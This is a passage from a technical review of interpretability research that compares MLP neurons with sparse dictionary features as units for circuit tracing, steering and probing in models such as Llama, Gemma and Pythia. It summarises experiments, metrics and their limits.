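| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.4 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +5.4 | +4.7 |

The core neurons make every day of the week more likely, and each day's own neurons determine which one the model says. Describing the core neurons as "days of the week" would be accurate, but nobody could use them to make the model say "Thursday" specifically. Switching them off to suppress one day would affect all seven.

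The neurons for Tuesday mainly suppress the other days. Amplifying them raises Tuesday's odds against Monday about 45-fold, since e^(0.5 + 3.3) is about 45, but nearly all of that comes from suppressing Monday. Amplifying them to get the model to mention Tuesday would therefore mostly stop it from mentioning the other days.

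## Circuits traced through neurons

Steering can show that certain neurons can change an output, but not which neurons the model normally uses or how many it needs. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Until 2026, the best-known comparisons found that circuits made of neurons had to be far larger than those made of dictionary features, but much of that gap turned out to depend on what the researchers had counted as a neuron.

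### Faithfulness and completeness

The main evidence comes from a subject-verb agreement task. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should score "have" higher than "has", and the difference between the two scores, m, measures how clearly it does so. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) set up the version of this task that later work adopted. That version has four sentence structures and pairs each sentence with a copy in which the subject is switched between singular and plural.

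To test a circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to its average activation over the dataset and measure m again. They also do the opposite, setting only the circuit's own units to their averages. This gives two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

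"With nothing" means that every unit is at its average. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with nothing, 3.3 with only the circuit and 1.2 without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 2.8/3.5, or 0.8, and completeness is 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because removing the circuit should leave none of the behaviour.

Both measures are necessary because models often have backup mechanisms. If two separate groups of neurons can each determine the verb alone, each group has a faithfulness of 1. But each also has a completeness of 1, because the remaining group still determines the verb when the other is removed.

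The averages cover both singular and plural sentences, so an ablated model still receives the information that a verb should come next and loses only the information about which form to use. Neurons that behave the same way in every sentence can therefore stay at their averages without lowering faithfulness. A small circuit with high faithfulness explains how the model chooses between "have" and "has", but not how it predicts that a verb comes next.

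### The early evidence against neuron circuits

Marks and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia 70M, using SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Each node in a circuit was one unit at one position in the sentence. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, but when they replaced the SAE features with neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. Removing a few nodes from a feature circuit destroyed the model's ability to choose the verb, but doing the same with neurons took hundreds.

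They also tested whether circuits could help repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. In one method, a person read the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a balanced set of biographies, where 50% for gender means the classifier no longer tracks gender.

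| Removed | Profession | Gender | Worst group, such as male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons most involved in detecting gender | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features most involved in detecting gender | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features a person judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |

The neurons did worse even though the researchers chose them with labelled data that the human judge never saw. Marks and colleagues could interpret essentially none of the neurons and gave up, so the table has no row for neurons that a person judged irrelevant.

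However, they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. Their results are therefore strong evidence against using the coordinates of MLP outputs and the residual stream, which have no privileged basis, but provide little evidence about MLP neurons.

This objection doesn't apply to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which compared transcoders with the raw neurons of an 18-layer model. Nearly all neurons are active on nearly every token, so the researchers set all activations below a threshold to zero and varied the threshold. Raising it leaves fewer and more interpretable neurons active but reproduces the MLP layers less accurately. Transcoders substantially outperformed neurons at every point of this trade-off. To compare circuits, the researchers chose the threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as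 the features of their smallest dictionaries.

But a threshold on activation is a crude way to pick neurons for a circuit. It discards weakly active neurons that the answer depends on and keeps strongly active ones that don't affect it. Choi and colleagues noticed that the neurons that matter most for an output are often not the most active ones. A fairer test would keep every neuron in the model and use the same gradient-based tracing to find the important ones. Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison is missing. Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that the rest of their method would work with MLP neurons and still give useful insights, and Shabalin and Piotrowski later built graphs from MLP neurons.

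Cross-layer transcoders can shorten circuits in a way that neurons can't. A model often repeats a computation over several layers, with each layer strengthening the result of the one before. When Ameisen and colleagues gave each layer its own transcoder, they found a chain of seven Copenhagen features on a prompt about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But it may also have hidden part of what the model does. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. Neuron circuits keep all such steps, so they are longer but follow the model's own structure.

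### Integrated gradients and RelP

In Llama 3.1 8B, a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million nodes, one for each neuron at each token. Removing them one at a time to measure their effects would take millions of runs. Researchers instead estimate each effect from gradients, which measure how much m would change if an activation changed slightly.

Integrated gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues used, works like Dai and colleagues' score for knowledge neurons but starts from a paired sentence instead of from zero. Researchers move the neuron from its activation on the paired sentence (v′) to its activation on the original one (v) in small steps, calculate the slope of m at each step, and take

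attribution = (v − v′) × average slope of m between v′ and v

If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the slope averages 0.2, the neuron contributes about 0.4 to the lead of "are" over "is". The method needs a backward pass for each step (ten in this case), and its estimates can be noisy in deep models.

RelP needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally, then treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by whatever fixed number gives the right result on that input. Attention weights and the normalisation divisor are held at their values from the normal run, and SiLU(z) becomes z times a constant. At the bottom of SiLU's dip, for example, z is about −1.28 and SiLU(z) is about −0.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero, which would imply that z has no influence on the result. RelP treats SiLU as multiplication by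 0.22 and attributes the whole −0.28 to z.

Gated neurons require one more correction, since they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. In the first section's example, the gate product is 3 and the up product is 2, so the activation is 0.95 × 3 × 2, or about 5.7. The gradient method attributes the full 5.7 to each product, because the activation would be zero if either product were. The total is 11.4, twice the real activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication. Otherwise, the attribution would double each time a path passed through an MLP layer.

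*RelP* (2025) checked the method against activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts and measures the result. In GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, RelP's estimates were closer to the measured effects than those of a plain gradient, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method independently at about the same time, were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. They also tested it on larger components, such as whole attention heads, in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where its average error was 0.08, the same as that of an older method that uses plain gradients. RelP's advantage may therefore be specific to fine-grained units.

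### About 200 neurons for choosing a verb

Arora and colleagues returned to the verb task with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons, MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream and SAE features in the same way, then built circuits from the top k units of each kind, varying k. They used 300 sentence pairs per structure to rank the units and 40 others to test the circuits.

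With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates with similar scores, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP's simplifications can't have inflated this result, because RelP is used only to select the neurons. The circuits are then tested on the unmodified model, where a badly chosen one would score worse.

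The ranking also works without paired sentences. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment using only the original sentences and a baseline of zero, and the circuits were again much smaller with neurons than with the other coordinates. This matters in practice because most behaviour doesn't come with matched pairs.

Many neurons in the circuits have roles that make sense for the task. In sentences that start like "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons track whether the subject is plural, both at the subject and at the word after it. At the last word, neurons in the last layers influence which verb form comes next. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 fires before forms of "be".

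The researchers worked out these roles by reading the top activations. Transluce's automatic descriptions were much less helpful. The description of the plural neuron's positive side begins "words indicating qualities or categories", and the one for the circuit's highest-scoring neuron mentions occurrences of "it" and "may".

A list of neurons also doesn't show how they interact. Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and estimated how much each one directly affects each later one. The strongest connections, about 100,000 of them, were enough for a faithfulness of over 80%. That is too many to read in a diagram, even if it may be a small share of all possible connections.

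### How far the result goes

Arora and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". The evidence supports this when Llama chooses between two verb forms. But that task is very simple, because the circuit only has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural, in sentences built from four templates. A behaviour that depends on many facts at once could require far more neurons, and it might also widen the gap in sparsity between neurons and SAE features.

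The circuit also covers only part of the model. In their tests, the researchers set only neurons to their averages and let the attention heads work normally. So 200 neurons are enough to represent what the MLP layers contribute to the choice, but not what the attention heads contribute.

Another limitation is the choice of dictionary. All the SAEs for Llama came from one public collection, Llama Scope, and had eight times as many features as the vectors have coordinates. A better dictionary might have given smaller circuits. But the SAE circuits could also include error nodes, each containing everything an SAE failed to reconstruct at one place. One error node can replace many features, so counting it as a single unit favours the SAEs.

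The results were slightly weaker in another family of models, Gemma 2. Circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates in Gemma 2 2B, and they were also substantially smaller in Gemma 2 9B. Arora and colleagues say the neurons approached the SAEs in the 2B model, even when the SAE dictionary had 65,000 features, and were competitive with them in the 9B model. The improvement over MLP outputs therefore seems robust, but exact equality with SAEs may be specific to Llama and its dictionaries.

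Circuit size also does not measure interpretability, since a circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons would score as well as one of 200 monosemantic neurons.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To see whether neuron circuits are readable, Arora and colleagues used the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which researchers at Anthropic had already studied with cross-layer transcoders. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down the intermediate step.

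They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and traced attribution back from the total score of the five most likely next tokens. They kept the 257 neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of that total. From these they picked 23 whose Transluce descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six categories: "Dallas" (2 neurons), "Texas" (2), "state" (6), "capital" (6), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). The transcoder study had found the same six categories in a different model.

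They then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

These interventions are better evidence than the labels alone, but the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, and −4 pushes a neuron far outside its normal behaviour. Steering random groups of the same size would show how easily such multipliers change an answer. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons because these were easy to interpret, which leaves the other 234 neurons (91% of the circuit) unexplained.

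The labels describe what the neurons do on this prompt, not in general. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Both fit their groups reasonably well here, but someone who saw the second neuron activate in a different text would have no reason to connect it with Austin.

Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron in layer 23, which Transluce describes as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset. For a majority of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

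This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' failure to change GPT-2 XL's answers by swapping single neurons, because their test required a neuron to carry a specific value. The neuron in layer 23 only has to signal that the answer should be a capital, and that signal is the same for every state.

### Other behaviours, and twelve excluded neurons

Arora and colleagues traced three more behaviours. The first was addition. They found the last-digit neurons mentioned earlier by ranking neurons on how well their attribution separated sums with a given last digit from all other sums, and the search succeeded for all ten digits. As a check, they repeated it for remainders after division by 3, 7 and other numbers that have no special role in decimal arithmetic, and found nothing. These neurons' descriptions seldom mention digits. One neuron that contributes when a sum ends in 7 has a description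 about years such as 2017 and 1797. The description is accurate, since both years end in 7, but it would not help anyone searching for arithmetic.

The antonym prompts asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language, and dozens tracked the word or the kind of quality it described, such as temperature. No single neuron represented the idea of an opposite. Nor did any neuron control the output language by itself, which fits the mixed results of steering with language neurons.

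In the third task, a user mentions a hobby or habit and asks the model for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox. The researchers traced which neurons led the model to fill in a particular gender. Some of these neurons had fitting descriptions, such as references to gender identity and pronouns.

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand in their case studies, including the question about Dallas, but not in the verb benchmark. They judged that these neurons, which are active on every prompt and at many positions, provide no useful information about a specific task. However, seven of the 12 still appear in the published table for the gender task, with average attributions of up to 13.5%, the highest in the table. None of the seven has a description.

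Excluding these neurons is reasonable if the aim is to find what distinguishes one task from another, but it means the published diagrams leave out some of the neurons that contribute most to the answer. The diagrams explain why the model said "Austin" rather than another word, but they don't fully explain how it produced an answer.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that, even without these neurons, a reasonably comprehensive circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. Choosing 23 of 257 neurons made the Dallas circuit readable, but the choice depended on knowing in advance which steps to look for.

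### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

*ADAG*, from the same group of researchers, automates this manual step. Its pipeline traces a circuit, groups the neurons and writes a description of each group.

The grouping uses two lists of numbers for each neuron. One records how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely next token. These lists can capture long-range effects, which matter more than descriptions based on top activations suggest. The researchers tested 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama and found that the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

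Two neurons belong together if both of their lists are similar. For each prompt, the pipeline measures the two similarities on a scale from −1 to 1, replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, the result is zero. Keeping such neurons in separate groups matters for steering, because their effects would cancel out if they were strengthened together.

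The rule works as intended. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had fully opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under three standard clustering methods. However, the groups are not very distinct. Their silhouette score was only 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16, on a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means groups that blend into each other. A researcher also has to choose the number of groups by hand.

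To test the descriptions, an expert and a language model both described eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question. Their descriptions of what activates a group had almost the same average score (0.78 and 0.77), but on descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. As in Transluce's earlier comparison, the model had an advantage, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts and had another model do the scoring.

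The pipeline, run entirely without human guidance, found much the same circuit as the manual study. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups individually had little effect.

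The researchers also tried a case with no known answer, a conversation in which a user in a hurry complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice and asks about some forgotten pills. Llama sometimes responds with dangerous instructions. The researchers traced circuits for about 150 variants of this prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. The table shows how often Llama's answers to the original prompt were harmful when the researchers switched a group off or doubled its activations, based on 50 answers per setting. Without steering, 28% of answers were harmful.

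| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups give a plausible explanation of the failure. Neurons that respond to "pills" normally steer the model towards a safe answer, and neurons that respond to "ridiculous" counteract that effect. Anyone trying to fix the model would find it useful to know that 13 neurons can raise the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although 21% of the answers also became incoherent.

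The last two labels imply the opposite of what happened when the groups were switched off. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled their rate. One likely reason is that the pipeline traces each group's effect on the first token of the answer, while harm depends on the text that follows. Automatic grouping can find neurons that affect the answer, but a researcher still has to steer each group to learn what it does.

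### Models built to have small circuits

All these methods look for small circuits in models whose training did nothing to encourage them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead encouraged such circuits by training small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer, few neurons are active at once, but their connections are unrestricted.

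Researchers extracted each circuit by pruning the model, using an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest set of units that could still do a task when everything else was fixed at its average. Circuits from weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

Some of these circuits are small enough to follow completely. In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

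Making the weights sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions, and the researchers struggled to keep larger models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The results show that neurons can be good units of explanation when training favours simple connections, but they don't establish this for the neurons of Llama or Claude.

Pruning can also be applied to ordinary models. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes whole components and single neurons together, and finds that many neurons inside supposedly important components are irrelevant to the task. This is a good reason to trace circuits neuron by neuron, since a circuit made of whole MLP layers would include the irrelevant neurons too.

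A critique published in February 2026 argued that circuits from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful, meaning that they do the task differently from the full model. Pruning makes this possible because it selects units only for getting the right answers. With millions of combinations to search, it may find units that can solve the task together once the rest of the model is frozen, even if the full model solves it another way. The faithfulness formula can't detect this because it compares only the outputs.

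Circuits found with RelP are less exposed to the problem because RelP ranks neurons by their estimated effect in the intact model, and nobody adjusts the selection afterwards to improve the test score. But a high faithfulness score still doesn't rule the problem out. A stronger test would compare the neurons' activations in the isolated circuit and in the full model, and check that intervening on one neuron changes later ones in the same way in both.

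## Dictionary features that match single neurons

For the question about Dallas, circuits of neurons and circuits of transcoder features contained the same six kinds of unit, although the circuits came from different models. This may be because many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Both have input and output weights, so researchers can check by comparing the weights of features with those of neurons.

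### Few matches in one layer of Gemma 2 2B

Ye and colleagues compared the neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with the 16,384 features of a public transcoder for that layer. For each feature, they found the neuron with the most similar output weights, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Only 527 features (3.2%) had a match above 0.9, and 66% had none above 0.3. They left the remaining 31%, which fell in between, unclassified.

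The two thresholds came from checking ten pairs by hand in each similarity range. More than 60% of the pairs above 0.9 fired on similar texts or on the same concept, while almost none of those below 0.3 did.

An annotator found a clear pattern in the top texts of 23 out of 50 matched features, but only 9 out of 50 unmatched neurons. Unmatched features did nearly as well, with a clear pattern in at least 20 out of 50 (the published counts leave out seven features). Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have produced the unmatched features by splitting mixed neurons into simpler parts, or may have created features that the MLP doesn't have.

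### Two directions for each neuron

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published a much broader comparison and reached a different conclusion. They first had to give each gated neuron a single input direction, because a transcoder feature has one set of input weights and a gated neuron has two. When the gate product is large, SiLU hardly changes it, so

activation ≈ gate product × up product

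Suppose the gate and up products are both 3. A small rise in either one then raises the activation by about three times as much, so the neuron's input direction is the sum of its gate weights and up weights. If the up product is −3 instead, the activation is about −9. It becomes more negative when the gate product rises or the up product falls, so the input direction is the gate weights minus the up weights.

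Each neuron therefore counts as two units, one for each sign, with opposite output weights. Measurements on 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly agreed with these directions. The approximation works only when activations are strong and the two products are similar in size.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both closely match those of the same neuron. Their threshold is a cosine of 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others. Chance can't explain such matches, since a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with the closest of the 20,480 neuron directions in a Gemma 3 4B layer. In most transcoders, the neuron features also form a visibly separate cluster, though the gap falls at a cosine anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

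The choice between 0.6 and 0.7 matters. The researchers took a sample of features in Gemma 3 4B whose output weights closely matched a neuron's, and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature fired. When the input weights also matched above 0.7, the median AUC was at least 0.98 (chance is 0.5). For the 15 features with an input match between 0.5 and 0.7, it was about 0.66. Similar output weights alone, the criterion Ye and colleagues used, are therefore weak evidence that a feature and a neuron respond to the same things.

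### Half of the activations, but few of the features

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives their results, in per cent, for four sizes of Gemma 3. All four transcoders have about 262,000 features per layer and come from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's public collection. The first column of figures shows the share of the dictionary needed to give every neuron one feature per sign.

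| Model | One feature per neuron and sign | Neuron features, share of dictionary (0.7, later half of layers) | Share of activations (0.7, later half) | Share of activations (0.6, two-thirds of the way up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3 | 3.6 | 48 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8 | 7.2 | 53 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.7 | 10.7 | 43 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4 | 17.7 | 55 | 83 |

The share of dictionary features that match single neurons grows with model size, but so does the number of neurons, and the two columns nearly agree. The growth therefore doesn't show that neurons in larger models are cleaner. The share of activations rises steadily only in the last column, which uses the looser threshold and a single layer.

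The claim that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers also depends on the threshold and the layers chosen. With a threshold of 0.6, at the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the share ranges from 38% to 83% across transcoders, and most exceed half. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the later half of the layers, the share ranges from 14% to 59%, and seven of the 13 transcoders exceed half.

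Much of the apparent conflict with Ye and colleagues comes from what each study counted. Neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other features on average, so a small part of the dictionary can produce most of its activations. If 7 features in 100 each fire 15 times as often as each of the other 93, they produce 105 of every 198 activations, or 53%. Ye and colleagues counted features rather than activations, and by that count most transcoder features don't match a neuron in either study.

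They also used a stricter threshold and looked only for matches with a positive cosine. Their search would miss a feature that copies the negative side of a neuron, because its output weights are opposite to the neuron's, with a cosine near −1. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested another transcoder for Gemma 2 2B with the same number of features per layer, and 22% to 24% of its features passed the 0.7 rule. The comparison is only approximate because this one is a cross-layer transcoder, but it suggests that threshold and sign explain much of the gap in feature counts.

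How common neuron features are also depends on the layer. In Gemma 3 4B, they are scarce in the first layers and become common about halfway through the model, which is where layer 13 is in Gemma 2 2B.

### Predictions, probes and graphs

If many features are near-copies of neurons, the neurons might be able to replace the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by replacing MLP layers with their top-k neurons. They measured the error in the reconstructed MLP outputs and how much the model's next-token predictions changed, using KL divergence. Without any adjustment, the neurons did badly on both measures. In Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average output.

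They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than they were with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still much higher than the transcoders'. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

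The comparison is uneven, however, because the matrices were trained directly for low KL divergence, while the public transcoders had no such correction. A transcoder with the same extra matrix and training might match or outperform the neurons.

Neurons did better than transcoder features in sparse probing, and they needed no extra training. For each of 113 classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, code and toxicity, the researchers picked the single neuron or feature that best separated the two classes. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons had an average AUC of 0.877 and features 0.849. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, features scored higher on 18, and the rest were practically ties. Neurons also did better in the other seven models tested. But a neuron or feature can score well without representing the property being classified, as Ye and colleagues' tests on a random model showed.

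Transcoders did better than neurons in some attribution graphs, which show how the units active on a prompt influence each other and the output. A graph's replacement score is the share of influence that passes through its units rather than through their reconstruction error. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the usual range, Gemma Scope's transcoders scored higher than top-k neurons, but transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained with a top-k rule did not.

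Neuron graphs can still help identify useful units. Gemma 3 27B writes increasingly distressed replies when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. Researchers used RelP and a language model filter to select 41 neurons related to apology and distress from neuron graphs, then multiplied those neurons' output weights by −4. The share of conversations rated as clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks didn't change. The researchers didn't try the same edit on 41 other neurons, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered.

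The last comparison, a sorting test, measured how coherent each unit's texts are. A language model read ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decided which unit an eleventh excerpt had activated. When all excerpts came from the strongest activations, the model was about as accurate for neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B as for transcoder features. When the ten examples came evenly from the whole range of activations, it was noticeably less accurate for neurons. Superposition would produce this pattern, as it does in the two-neuron layer.

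### Does a feature do what the MLP does?

A transcoder could produce the same outputs as a layer but compute them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example in which a layer takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, and the transcoder's training data repeat the point (1, 1, 1) many times. The transcoder learns a feature that fires on this point and writes (1, 1, 1). That output is correct, but the layer doesn't treat the point differently from any other.

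The real layer and the memorised version give identical outputs but have different Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate rises slightly. In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input, so at (1, 1, 1) the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the memorised version, every output depends equally on all three inputs, so all nine entries are the same. The cosine between the two tables, flattened into vectors, is only 0.58.

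Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this cosine between transcoders and the MLPs they imitate. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together. In late layers, top-k neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoders.

This test favours neurons by construction. As Olah explains, the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum with one term for each active neuron, made from its input and output weights. Gated layers work similarly. Keeping only the top-k neurons preserves some of these terms exactly and drops the rest, whereas a transcoder has to learn its terms from data. The neurons' high score is therefore not evidence that they are the right units.

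Superposition makes the problem worse. Suppose ten neurons with perpendicular weights are equally active and together represent one feature. The neurons reproduce the Jacobian perfectly and score 1. A single transcoder feature that reads the average of their input directions and writes the average of their output directions scores only 0.32, even if it perfectly summarizes what they represent. Olah similarly warns that a perfect match may not be desirable, because part of the Jacobian reflects other features that share the same neurons.

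But each of the ten neurons alone would also score 0.32. Comparing one feature with another is therefore much fairer than comparing totals, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did this too. Individual neuron features again scored higher than other features. This is evidence against the other features, because we would expect them to score about as well if they accurately summarized small groups of active neurons. It concerns only small changes to the input, though. The study did not test whether larger interventions on a feature have the same effects in the transcoder and the MLP.

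A related problem affects cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a toy model that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same answers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a cross-layer feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They suggest that such features don't follow the model's computation. But a feature that correctly combined computation from several layers would also resemble no single neuron, so the correlation can't show that these features are unfaithful.

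### Which features come back in a second training run

Another way to judge features is to train a dictionary twice and see which features reappear. This test has no built-in bias towards neurons, because it doesn't use the neurons' weights to decide whether a feature has reappeared.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if both its input and output weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. By this rule, two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE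 appeared in none of the others.

Shared features had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning and still depend on the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

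Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar rule to pairs of top-k transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. These transcoders kept 64 features per token.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
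| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

At every dictionary size, about nine in ten neuron features recur when training begins from different starting weights. A dictionary with roughly 30 times as many features has little more than twice as many recurring ones, so most of the extra features depend on the starting weights. The contrast was even sharper in SAEs trained on the layer's output, where 83% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of other features.

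Transcoders with JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each feature its own learned threshold, gave very different results. In a transcoder with about 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80% of the recurring features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for this group. Most of the public transcoders they examined use JumpReLU, so the claim that only neuron features are stable doesn't hold for the most widely used kind.

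Features that fail to recur may not be just noise either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and found that these unstable features cluster in much the same part of the space each time. Two SAEs may cover the same plane but use different axes within it. However, the shared region had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, so it narrows down the unstable features only slightly. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

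### How far training moves a feature

A feature might differ between runs because training hardly changed it. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the starting and final weights of their top-k transcoders. The input weights of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their starting weights. Other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting weights, and many were above 0.8. But in the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that still fired had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

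The researchers also trained transcoders with input weights initialized to neuron directions plus a little noise. After training, 92% of the features had input weights with a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization. The reconstruction error was only slightly higher than with random initialization. The training objective apparently does not determine many of the input directions, so the number of neuron features in a dictionary depends partly on how its weights were initialized.

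### Line breaks and addition

Two case studies tested whether features with a known role are neuron features. The first used text wrapped at a fixed width, where a model must track its position in the line to predict the next line break. Researchers at Anthropic had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each fire around a particular character position. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and looked for similar features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B. Seven of the eight clearest features had a partner neuron that peaked at the same position, and most of those seven also matched their partner neuron in weights. A looser search across all layers found 142 candidates, of which 27 were neuron features, but some of the candidates barely tracked position.

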